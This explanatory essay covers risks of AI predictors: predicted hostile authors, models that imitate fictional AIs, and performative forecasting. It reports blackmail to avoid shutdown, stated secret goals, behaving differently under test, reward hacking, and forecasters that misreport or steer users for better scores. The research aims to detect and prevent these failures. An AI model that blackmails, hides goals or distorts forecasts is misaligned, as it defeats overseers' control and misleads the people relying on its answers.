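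These inferences can run backwards in time. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably there yesterday. The inferences also depend on what other information the predictor has. If a model is told that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, it might infer that he went home to his family if it has little information about him, or that there was an earthquake if it has the information that he grew up there.

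The author of a text is one of these hidden facts. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI", and it generated several bland paragraphs followed by a statement that an AI writer had written the article. When they asked for the author right after the heading, it output "Sophia". The bland paragraphs may have changed the model's prediction of the author, but its later training may also have biased it towards describing itself as an AI.

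Asking a predictor for better work makes it more likely to predict what an AI would write. An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by exceptional humans in 1990, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly played by a machine. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same to happen with research and other writing as AI improves. Asking for work from the future has a similar effect, because there will probably be more AIs then, and more powerful ones.

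Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a predictor gives a 30% chance that an AI wrote an article on dam safety, and that a tenth of those AIs are hostile. Hostile authorship then has a probability of 3%. Now a user asks for an article of such high quality that an AI author has a 1 in 4 chance of producing it and a human author only 1 in 100. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an AI author becomes

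(0.30 × 1/4) / (0.30 × 1/4 + 0.70 × 1/100) = 0.075 / 0.082 ≈ 91%

If hostile and harmless AIs are equally capable, a tenth of this probability, or about 9%, is the chance that the author is a hostile AI. Although the user asked only for a better article, the request tripled the chance of a hostile author.

| Request | Human author | Harmless AI | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any article on dam safety | 70% | 27% | 3% |
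| A very good one | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| A very good one, when hostile AIs always write very good ones | 7% | 65% | 29% |
| A very good one, from a world where AIs write only 1% of articles | 80% | 18% | 2% |

In the third row, hostile AIs deliberately write what users will ask for. Hubinger and colleagues consider this possible for a hostile superintelligence, which could make the world match whatever text people give their predictors. In the fourth row, AI-written articles are rare to begin with, but AI authorship still rises from 1% to 20%.

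None of these probabilities is a mistake. If 9% is the right chance of a hostile author, a perfect predictor has to produce hostile text 9% of the time. A developer who forced the chance down to 1% would make the articles safer but increase the expected log loss on this request by up to 0.12 nats. If a perfect predictor has no freedom to steer people, it also can't change its predictions to protect them.

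The danger from a hostile author depends on how people use the text. A sonnet by a hostile author is probably harmless, but a design for a dam's control software could contain a flaw that no reviewer finds. Hubinger and colleagues use AI safety research as their example, though they expect the same problems with any equally hard task. A hostile AI could publish a solution that would mislead anyone who saw it, and a predictor asked for next year's solution might output its best guess at that text. They argue that the predictor wouldn't need to be superintelligent for its output to be dangerous, because it would be unwise to trust even a human researcher who was doing their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write. The training data wouldn't need to contain text by hostile AIs either, as long as the predictor gives some probability to their existence.

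They therefore conclude that predictors reduce the overall risk only if people can somehow keep them from predicting hostile AIs. Predicting the future is dangerous if such AIs are likely to exist in it, and fairly safe only if they are unlikely, in which case people were fairly safe anyway.

### Ways to keep the predicted author human

The wording of a request affects what a model attempts. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a heading that promised a full solution to the AI alignment problem, it wrote that no single solution exists. When they attributed the document to the Alignment Research Center, it produced a report presented as a solution. They caution that the report was only a prediction of such an article, and not necessarily the model's best attempt at solving the problem.

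One proposal is to describe a world with few AIs. The user could condition on reports that a disaster had destroyed computer chip factories, or even on a nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. Nobody has to want these events, because the user only asks what people would write if they happened.

But a prompt can specify only what has been reported, and a hostile superintelligence could have faked the reports. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to such an AI already existing and faking them, and 1 in 10,000 to the events happening in the ordinary way. The hostile explanation is then ten times as likely. This comparison also depends on the predictor's probabilities, not the user's. If the predictor assigns a much lower probability to nuclear war than the user does, a hostile AI may be its more likely explanation for a scenario that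 the user thinks is safe.

Developers could also change the training text. If they train only on text from before AI writing became common, and ask only about that period, the predictor will initially assign a much lower probability to AI authors, but it will lack all later knowledge. If they keep recent text and ask about an invented past, the predictor may treat the request as fiction or manipulation, because its training data shows that those events never happened. Removing all AI-written text might train the predictor to expect none in its training data. But a few missed documents would contradict that pattern, and a hostile AI could still influence the data by persuading people to write what it wants.

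Another approach is to divide the work into many small requests, each easy enough that a human author remains likely. The user can't simply include earlier answers in later requests, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight looks even more like the work of an AI. Each request also adds a chance of a hostile answer. If that chance is 9% and independent for each request, the user should expect about one hostile answer in every eleven requests. The risk grows more slowly with the number of requests if the predictor assigns a probability near 0 or 1 to hostile AIs existing, because the answers will then tend to be all hostile or all safe.

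Some proposals accept that an AI may be the author. The user could condition on a world where developers build AIs by a safe method, but someone would have to know of such a method, and could then use it directly. The user could also accept only proofs that a computer can check. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people can't express most of what they want from a powerful AI as such proofs, and that a text may still affect its readers.

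Hubinger and colleagues' last proposal is to limit how demanding the requests are. The user starts with requests that people could easily fulfil, makes them gradually more demanding, and stops when the answers no longer improve, because going further adds risk without adding ability. They think careful conditioning might safely elicit work up to the level of the best imaginable group of humans. Above that level, the request itself implies that an AI wrote the work.

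### The predictor and its characters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2023 that training on human writing does not limit a system to human ability, because predicting all the text on the internet is harder than being any of the people who wrote it. Someone can multiply two large primes and publish the product followed by the factors, but a predictor that sees only the product has to factor it to predict what comes next. The predictor also has to foresee experimental results that scientists copied from a notebook, and to anticipate as it goes along a rap verse that may have taken its writer an hour. The training loss therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, and Yudkowsky thought it would be surprising if systems trained this way ended up thinking as humans do.

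One reader replied to Yudkowsky's post that people also face a prediction task without limits. Part of what a brain does is predict what the senses will report, and doing this perfectly would also require understanding nearly everything. Comparing a perfect text predictor with an ordinary human therefore compares what one task would demand in full with how well people actually perform another. On this view, people and language models differ because they learn from different data and have different designs, not because one task is harder. Yudkowsky agreed that human tasks are not easier in principle. He said he had only wanted to refute the idea that a model trained on human text cannot exceed human ability, and he is right on that narrower point.

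Another reader saw no reason to expect existing designs to approach perfect prediction, and added that even an implausibly good predictor might be harmless. Text that manipulated people and took over the world would be a prediction error, because none of the sources being predicted would have written it, unless the model predicted that its own output was among them. Someone replied that this argument assumes the system really pursues the task it was trained on. The exception also matters more than the reader allowed, because manipulative text can be the correct prediction once AIs are among the possible authors.

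One reader, citing an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, said that every word a model generates takes it further from the human writing it learned from. In a chess commentary, it may write that a queen was captured when it wasn't, then continue as if that were true. Another reader replied that prompts also differ from the training text, and that the model's own words are at least generated to resemble it. A model can predict human text very accurately one word at a time and still make errors in text it writes itself.

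Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022) gives the best-known account of how a predictor relates to the authors and characters it predicts. It compares a model such as GPT to the laws of physics, which govern a kind person, a cruel one and a rock without sharing any of their aims. A model, which the essay calls a simulator, can likewise produce many characters, or simulacra. The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a system whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of its own power. The model doesn't share its characters' goals. It will continue a story in which the villain fails as readily as one in which he succeeds, and the villain may vanish when the scene changes.

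If this is right, a predictor can write as a hostile agent without being hostile, but its text can still harm people who act on it. Conjecture cites another writer's point that a model's outputs can be as dangerous as those of an agent that cares about their consequences, even if the model doesn't care.

The distinction is also less clear after further training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure whether this account is complete. The possibilities range from the model being a neutral engine, with any goals belonging to the Assistant, to the model having goals of its own and merely playing the Assistant.

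One experiment tests the neutral view. In the prompt, the user promised the model one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, then began to announce the result, leaving the model to complete the sentence. One task was among those Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, and the other was harmful and among those it least prefers. In one case, the model continued with the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions that varied the tasks and switched the sides of the coin. The base model usually gave each side a probability of about 50%.

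A fair coin has a known probability, so this preference is measurable as a loss of accuracy. In the example above, the excess log loss is about 1.6 nats, compared with zero for a forecast of 50%. Under the no-room argument, a system that leans towards an outcome should lose accuracy in this way. Marks and colleagues don't conclude that the model has goals of its own. The Assistant's preferences may have leaked into other text, or the model may have learned to tell stories in which things go the way the Assistant likes.

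### Models that behave like the AIs they have read about

If a predictor can take on the character of an author, it can also take on the character of an AI as described in its training text. When Marks and colleagues made Claude Opus 4 begin its private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model gave its goal as making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that later training had encouraged this answer. They also describe a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it adds certain notes to its code only during tests. The model then added the notes when it was told, or could infer, that it was being tested.

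More harmful behaviour may have a similar origin. In 2025, Anthropic put models in a fictional scenario where they could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Euronews (2026) reported that the company came to believe the behaviour originated in internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

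*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer account of this research, suggests that the model read the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which suggests that a new name weakened the effect of its safety training. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories unrelated to blackmail about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

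These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, since good stories could help no matter what caused the problem. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the cause more directly by training four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and learned from about 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from ordinary text. Another learned from text with most discussion of AI removed, which meant replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents written by other models, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

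The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. Of these scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the extra documents dealt with similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

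| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and the bad ones had no effect on the textbook questions. All four models then went through the same assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with the bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one, so the results don't support a simple rule that examples of bad behaviour make a model behave badly. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to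 train away.

The models were small by current standards, and the researchers had the resources to train each version only once. The questions also measured what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose, not what it would do with real tools over a long task.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tried the method on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. One version of the model was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then received training in reasoning but no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences than Tice and colleagues had found. On conversations unlike the documents, the two versions trained on documents usually did about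 equally well, and at least as well as the third. On one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. On tasks where the models acted as agents, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may help by making the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. It used only one type of document, totaling about 340 million tokens, so its results don't rule out better versions of the method. Anthropic's documents described Claude itself and the reasons for its principles. Anthropic found that models that started out better aligned remained so through later reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The difference in documents might explain the contrast in results, but nobody has tested the two approaches on the same model.

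In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that training a model on documents can change its answers without changing how later training affects it. They trained models on documents that described reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score in training) as acceptable. The models then gave favorable answers about reward hacking, but still became broadly misaligned when further training taught them to do it. An instruction presenting the exploits as acceptable during that later training prevented the misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can reliably add new associations but have unpredictable effects when they have to override old ones.

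The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the first stage of training has only a minor influence on a model's overall alignment and that later stages matter much more. OpenAI's results fit this view better than Anthropic's. There is strong evidence that descriptions of AI influence how small base models predict an AI will behave. The evidence is much weaker for highly trained agents, where the effect seems to depend on the documents and on what the model learns afterwards. *Social Priors* (October 2026) extends this research to descriptions of AIs' users and finds that they can shape how models trust and cooperate.

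### Whether the question is to blame

If a saboteur extracts a plan from a predictor with 10,000 questions, or operators obey every rating it gives, any harm from its accurate answers is largely their fault rather than the predictor's. The saboteur knows what they are doing, and the operators have chosen not to think for themselves. Developers still have to decide whom the predictor should answer.

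The defence is weaker for someone who makes a reasonable request for a very good article on dam safety and gets one that a hostile AI might have written. To see the danger, the user would have to know what probability the predictor assigns to AI authors, what share of them it predicts to be hostile, and how much the required quality favours them. Hubinger and colleagues think people could ask the predictor for some of these probabilities when the request concerns the future, but expect this to be much harder when the request describes an alternative version of the present. Even with all these figures, the user could only describe a text and could not simply specify that its author was honest.

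Predictive accuracy also can't explain why models differ. Tice and colleagues asked their four base models the same questions, and on those drawn from articles, the models chose the misaligned action between 9% and 51% of the time. Each model had learned to predict its own training text, and comparing their losses on that text would not show which model to prefer. A developer who adds stories about well-behaved AIs to the training text has already decided how an AI should behave, and that decision requires a standard other than accuracy.

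## When a prediction changes what happens

Some forecasts affect the outcomes they predict. A published forecast of a bank run may lead customers to withdraw their money, and a forecast of heavy traffic may keep drivers at home. In such cases, proper scoring rules no longer guarantee honesty, and several answers may be equally accurate, or none may be accurate.

### A bank run with three true forecasts

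Suppose a newspaper publishes a predictor's estimate *p* of the chance that a bank will suffer a run this month. Let the response function *f*(*p*) be the chance of a run after people have read the estimate. Customers withdraw more readily when the forecast is higher:

*f*(*p*) = 0.05 + 0.9(3*p*² − 2*p*³)

If the newspaper forecasts a 0% chance of a run, the chance is still 5%, and if it forecasts 100%, the chance is only 95%. A forecast *p* is a fixed point if *p* = *f*(*p*), meaning that the chance of a run equals the forecast after the newspaper announces it. This function has three fixed points, at about 6%, 50% and 94%.

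The expected Brier loss of an announced forecast is

(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*))

As with the rain forecast, the first term is the error and the second is the uncertainty in the outcome, but this predictor can change the uncertainty.

| Announced forecast | True chance once announced | Error term | Uncertainty term | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0.003 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
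| 1.4% | 5.1% | 0.001 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| 5.9% | 5.9% | 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 94.1% | 94.1% | 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 98.6% | 94.9% | 0.001 | 0.048 | 0.049 |

The forecasts of 6% and 94% are both true and have the same loss, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer a calm month to a probable run. The argument that a perfect predictor cannot steer events assumed that each question has a single best answer. Here two answers are equally good, so a predictor could choose whether a run on the bank is likely without losing any accuracy.

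Scoring for accuracy can even favour the run. If panic were more reliable, so that the upper fixed point was at 99%, the loss there would be about 0.01, and a predictor that chose the best-scoring true forecast would announce the run.

False forecasts get the best scores. If the newspaper announces 1.4%, the true chance becomes 5.1%. But that forecast keeps customers slightly calmer than the honest 6% would, and the drop in uncertainty outweighs the penalty for the error. Even a forecast of zero scores better than the honest one. Switching to the log loss reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. The best forecast on the calm side is then about 3.4%, which produces a true chance of 5.3%.

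### Fixed data and influenced data

Developers usually train predictors on data that already exist, such as last year's bank records. To see how this differs from scoring a forecast on events it has influenced, let *p* be the forecast that people read and *q* the forecast under evaluation. The expected loss of *q* is

*L*(*q*, *p*) = *f*(*p*)(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *f*(*p*))*q*²

With last year's records, *p* is whatever forecast people read last year, and nothing about *q* can change it. The loss is then lowest at *q* = *f*(*p*), an honest estimate of the chance of a run under last year's forecast. If the developer instead scores each forecast on what happens after its own publication, *q* and *p* are the same number. Raising the forecast then changes the loss at the rate

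2(*p* − *f*(*p*)) + *f*′(*p*)(1 − 2*p*)

where *f*′(*p*) is the slope of the response function. The first term pulls the report towards the truth. The second reflects the gain from making the outcome more predictable, and it disappears only if the forecast is 50% or small changes to it have no influence. At the honest forecast of 6%, the second term is about 0.26, so a predictor can reduce its loss by reporting a little less.

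Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the subject its current name in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that its own use produces. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the first model's use produces. In the bank example, the optimal forecasts are 1.4% and 98.6%, and the stable ones are the three fixed points. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes the process as a loop in which developers optimize a model, its use changes the data, and they optimize again.

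For the bank, this loop leads to a true forecast, but the starting point determines which one. If the newspaper first announces 40%, the next forecasts are 37%, 32% and 27%, and they keep falling towards 6%. If it starts at 60%, they rise through 63%, 68% and 73% towards 94%, so a run becomes likely even though nobody decided in favour of one.

A stable forecast can also have the worst possible score. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that methods for finding stable points sometimes converge to the model with the highest loss on the data it induces. Suppose an event has a 50% chance before any forecast, and announcing a forecast moves that chance four-fifths of the way to the announced figure. Repeated retraining then leads to 50%, the only true forecast, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. Every other forecast has a lower expected loss. Announcing 100%, for instance, makes the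 event 90% likely and has an expected loss of only 0.10. If the goal is true forecasts, the fault is in the loss rather than the stable forecast.

An extreme case is a system that predicts what a camera will record and can also tamper with the camera. If the footage is live, the system could cover the lens, predict a black image forever and always be right. This wouldn't work with old footage, because the recording already exists. A system that only outputs predictions couldn't cover the lens itself, but its predictions might lead people to do it. Finnveden accepts that prediction may be misaligned when people act on the answers, since the predictions with the lowest loss might be those that cause people to make the world as predictable as possible. He adds that the world would be pretty predictable if everyone were dead. This doesn't settle whether training would produce a predictor that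 pursues such outcomes.

### How far the best report is from the truth

The distortion depends on how strongly forecasts affect events. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) derive an upper limit on it in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier rule, the gap between the best-scoring report and the resulting true chance is at most the steepest rate at which the true chance changes with the forecast, multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. If raising the forecast by ten percentage points never changes the true chance by more than two, the gap can't exceed ten points.

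*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives an example of the effect in which only one forecast would be true once announced. An event has a 70% chance if nobody forecasts it, and announcing a forecast moves that chance a fifth of the way towards the reported figure. By Chan's formula, an expert gets the best expected score by reporting about 77%, which makes the true chance 71%. Experts gain by overstating the chance of events they believe are likely and understating the chance of events they believe are unlikely.

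Chan also considers forecasts that make the predicted outcome less likely. If a newspaper calls an election nearly certain, the favourite's supporters may stay at home, which makes the result closer. In this model an expert gains by reporting a figure nearer to 50%. A developer who doesn't know how people will react therefore can't correct all forecasts in the same direction.

One of Chan's remedies is to audit the expert and impose a penalty that grows with the misreport. In the 70% example, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the report and 70% lowers the expert's best report from 77% to 72.5%. A fixed salary plus audits would remove the incentive to misreport completely. But Chan points out that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm this way, and the auditor would need to know roughly what the right forecast was.

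Oesterheld and colleagues looked for scoring rules that avoid the problem. They proved that for every strictly proper rule, some response function has only one fixed point, and that point is not the best report. If the response function is smooth and varies at random in a sufficiently general way, the best report is almost never a fixed point, unless it forecasts an outcome with certainty. This is consistent with the formula above, where the incentive to distort disappears only in special cases.

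For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best report arbitrarily close to a true one, provided that the designer knows a limit on the forecast's influence. Under these rules, the penalty for an error depends enormously on where it occurs. Suppose the true chance can change as fast as the forecast, and the designer will tolerate a gap of one percentage point between the two. The paper's formula then implies that the penalty for a small error near 67% must be about 4,000 times the penalty for the same error near 50%. A model trained this way might be much worse at forecasts near 50%. They prove that every rule that achieves this precision has a similar defect. For three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

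To see how large the errors might be, the researchers simulated 1,000 randomly chosen linear response functions with five outcomes and the Brier score, and 948 of the simulations finished in time. The distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. An error of 0.10 could mean that the report shifts seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The researchers chose these functions for convenience, so the figures don't show how much real forecasts would mislead.

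Changing the procedure works better than changing the scoring rule. A developer can hold the outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast, then publish it and repeat, as in the retraining loop. Prediction markets can also produce nearly true forecasts if each trader is too small to move the price much, since such traders gain little by trying to influence the event. Both methods remove the incentive to lie, but they don't give anyone a reason to reach the 6% forecast rather than the 94% one.

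### Forecasts for each possible response

Sometimes every possible forecast is wrong because of how people respond to it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a Covid-19 example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. If the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, officials impose social distancing and there are few cases. If it is 50% or lower, they do nothing and there are many.

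This requires a sudden jump in the response. A continuous response function always has at least one fixed point, because its curve starts at or above zero and ends at or below one, so it must meet the line *f*(*p*) = *p* somewhere. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) recounts that economists including Herbert Simon used a more general version of this argument in 1954 to show that correct public predictions are possible. If the officials' choice changed gradually from near certain inaction to near certain distancing as the forecast passed 50%, a forecast of about 50% could be true, but it would give them very little information.

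Boeken and colleagues recommend asking for two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. The forecasts of few cases with distancing and many without it are both true whatever the officials decide, because they affect the epidemic only through that decision. Conditional forecasts restore a right answer, but they don't guarantee that a forecaster will give it. In the earlier choice between a levee and a spillway, a false forecast for the option not taken didn't lower the predictor's score, and a false forecast can even raise it.

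Suppose a farmer will plant whichever crop a forecaster says has the higher chance of a good harvest. The true chances are 50% for barley and 25% for beans. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the farmer plants barley and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for barley and 25% for beans, the farmer plants beans and the expected loss falls to about 0.19, because the bean harvest is easier to predict. The false report also halves the farmer's chance of a good harvest.

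Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule works for every way people might respond to conditional forecasts. One way around this is to reward the forecaster for how well things turn out for the farmer, with a small bonus for accuracy. The forecaster then has no reason to recommend beans, but someone has to state how good each outcome is for the farmer.

Another remedy is to score only a forecast's error and leave out the uncertainty of the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives the same forecast *q* for *n* similar cases, and the event occurs in a share *r* of them. The score is

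(*r* − *q*)² − *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1)

On average this equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true chance, so making the event more predictable no longer helps. The method needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast and conditions, and a single election or war provides only one. It also gives the bank's three fixed points the same score, since none of them has error.

A third approach, described in *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), is to make predictors compete. Two or more predictors forecast the result of each action, and each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A decision-maker can then judge each action by its most favourable forecast and take the action whose forecast is best.

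In the farm example, suppose two predictors both report 20% for barley and 25% for beans. The farmer plants beans and both predictors score zero. If one of them switches to an honest 50% for barley, the farmer plants barley. The honest predictor's expected loss is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest one's expected score is 0.09. If one predictor falsely reports 90% for beans, the farmer plants them, but that predictor loses heavily to a rival that reports the correct figure. Making the harvest more predictable helps both predictors equally, so it gives neither an advantage.

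Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor gains by changing its own report, the decision-maker takes the truly preferred action and receives an honest forecast for it. Among rules that don't favor one outcome over another, only zero-sum rules can guarantee this, so honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

Hudson also tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately adjusted each model according to its influence on the choice of action. Models trained on their own accuracy became very good at forecasting the outcome of whichever action was chosen, because they steered the decision-maker towards actions with predictable outcomes. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When each model competed with a copy of itself, its accuracy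 and the decision-maker's results both kept rising. Competition also removed steering that a model had already learned. One version of it did this faster and more completely than training that only removed the reward for steering.

The proofs assume that all predictors know the true probabilities, and Hudson lists weakening this assumption as future work. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants but doesn't specify the dishes. A predictor could say that the professor won't enjoy the meal, which would lead the professor to order something cheap and make the forecast come true. Adding dishes to the list would solve this. Hudson shows that people can search even a very long list with few comparisons, but they still have to think of the details that matter.

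### One answer or the whole series

A predictor can also influence which questions come next. In Finnveden's example, a wrong answer leads to ten easy questions. Suppose an honest answer has an expected loss of 0.2, a wrong answer 0.5, an ordinary question 0.2 and an easy question zero.

| | Loss on this answer | Loss on the next ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
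| Wrong answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Although the wrong answer does much better under the total loss, Finnveden expects ordinary training to remove it eventually, because the honest answer does better under separate scoring. The wrong answer might persist somewhat longer than usual, since easy questions lead to smaller corrections. He also doubts that a model would learn to avoid a correct answer just because ten hard questions follow it, though he is unsure whether training would stabilize. He does expect a robot trained by reinforcement learning to try to control its future challenges, because its training adds up rewards over time.

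Even the choice between adding up accuracy and adding up errors changes an oracle's incentives, though neither choice ties them to what its users want to know. Hudson and Treutlein explain that an oracle benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions if it maximizes its total accuracy, and from people no longer asking questions if it minimizes its total inaccuracy.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves described similar cases for beliefs in "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013). In one of them, Emily sees a child playing in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her degree of belief that there is a child in front of her is *x*, each of the ten will come out with a chance of 1 − *x*/2. If she fully believes what she sees, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and her beliefs about them have a total expected Brier loss of 2.5. If she convinces herself that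 nobody is there, that false belief has a loss of 1, but all ten children are certain to come out and she can predict this perfectly, so her total loss is only 1.

Most people would call Emily irrational if she did this, even though her beliefs would be more accurate overall. Judging each belief separately removes the problem, because her belief about the child in front of her then counts as wrong. Judging each of an oracle's answers separately also protects its users from answers that give up accuracy on one question to gain it on others.

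Separate scoring doesn't help with the bank run, because the forecast affects the event it predicts, and the best-scoring answer is false even when nobody asks another question. Separate scoring can also fail under an outer process of the kind Shah described, for example when developers train a population of models and keep the best performers. Hudson and Treutlein describe another failure, in which an oracle reasons about copies of itself. Each copy might accept a small loss on its own question because it takes its choice as evidence that the other copies will choose the same way, and if they all do, everyone's questions become easier. Such an oracle could steer events over many questions even though it aims to score well on only one.

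### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong proposed a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. During training, a random device occasionally hides an answer until the outcome is known, and the developers score only the hidden answers. A hidden answer can't influence its outcome, so ordinary proper scoring rules reward honesty again. Answers that people read provide no training signal, so if the device hides one answer in a hundred, the developers need a hundred questions for each one they can use for training.

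A counterfactual oracle's answer may still be the wrong one to publish. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 20% if no forecast appears. A perfect counterfactual oracle reports 20%, but publishing that figure lowers the chance to 14%. Heitzig objects that anyone who has read the answer knows they are not in the world it describes. The objection matters less for warnings. Officials can use a forecast that there would be many Covid-19 cases if no forecast appeared, because they want to know what would happen if they did nothing.

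Hidden answers can also leak, because people who want an answer to an important question may ask it repeatedly in different words. Suppose they ask it ten times and the device hides each answer with a probability of 1%. When one answer is hidden, the chance that the other nine are hidden too is one in 10¹⁸, so practically every scored answer concerns an event that the oracle's other answers have influenced. Hiding answers doesn't fix the scoring of totals either, since an oracle could distort its published answers to get easier questions later.

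Hudson and Treutlein think we should aim for consequence-blind oracles, which ignore the effects of their own predictions when choosing what to predict. A counterfactual oracle may lack this property, because it can describe an imaginary world accurately, or be rewarded for doing so, while still considering how its answer will affect the real one. Counterfactual questions make an oracle safer only to the extent that they make it consequence-blind.

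A blind oracle still has to predict a world in which people read forecasts, possibly including its own. One suggestion is that it assume a simple formula supplies the published forecast. If the formula gives 10% for the bank run, the oracle works out how customers would respond to a 10% forecast and reports 7.5%. After publication the true chance is 6.5%, so the error is small. If the formula gives 60%, the oracle reports 63% and the true chance is 68%. The oracle cannot steer the outcome in either case, but whoever chooses the formula decides whether the forecast calms customers or alarms them.

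### Oracles that predict one another

Hiding an oracle's answer has little effect if people can read another oracle's answer to the same question. In Hudson and Treutlein's example, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle predicts the price as if nobody will read its own forecast, but it has to account for the effect of the other's.

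The bank shows what follows. Let the two forecasts be *a* and *b*. If customers respond to the forecast that they can read, the correct answers satisfy

*a* = *f*(*b*) and *b* = *f*(*a*)

Suppose *a* were smaller than *b*. A lower forecast produces a lower chance of a run, so *f*(*a*) would be smaller than *f*(*b*), which means *b* would be smaller than *a*. This is a contradiction, and the same argument rules out *a* being larger. The two forecasts must therefore be equal, and the only solutions are the original fixed points of 6%, 50% and 94%. Each oracle ignores its own influence, but their forecasts together can still bring about either calm or panic, as a single ordinary predictor's could.

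The developers could instead ask each oracle to imagine a world where it doesn't exist. But people in that world would still want an answer, and they might build another oracle. That oracle would also have to imagine a world without itself, and so on, until the chain again ended in a fixed point. Imagining a world with no oracles at all would break the chain, but that world is quite unlike ours, and Hudson and Treutlein know of no way to train an oracle to predict it, because nobody can observe outcomes there. A reader of their post suggested imagining a world where oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions, so people would have no reason to build a second oracle. This world is closer to ours, but developers could still only observe outcomes in a world where people read other forecasts.

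### Choosing between true forecasts

If an oracle predicts that someone's decision will turn out badly for them, they can decide differently, and the prediction no longer holds. Hudson and Treutlein think this makes many fixed points fairly benign. But they note an exception for cases where each person does best by going along with a bad outcome, as when people sell their shares because everyone expects the market to fall. Similarly, in a bank run, a customer who expects the others to withdraw their money should withdraw it as well, even though all of them would be better off if nobody did.

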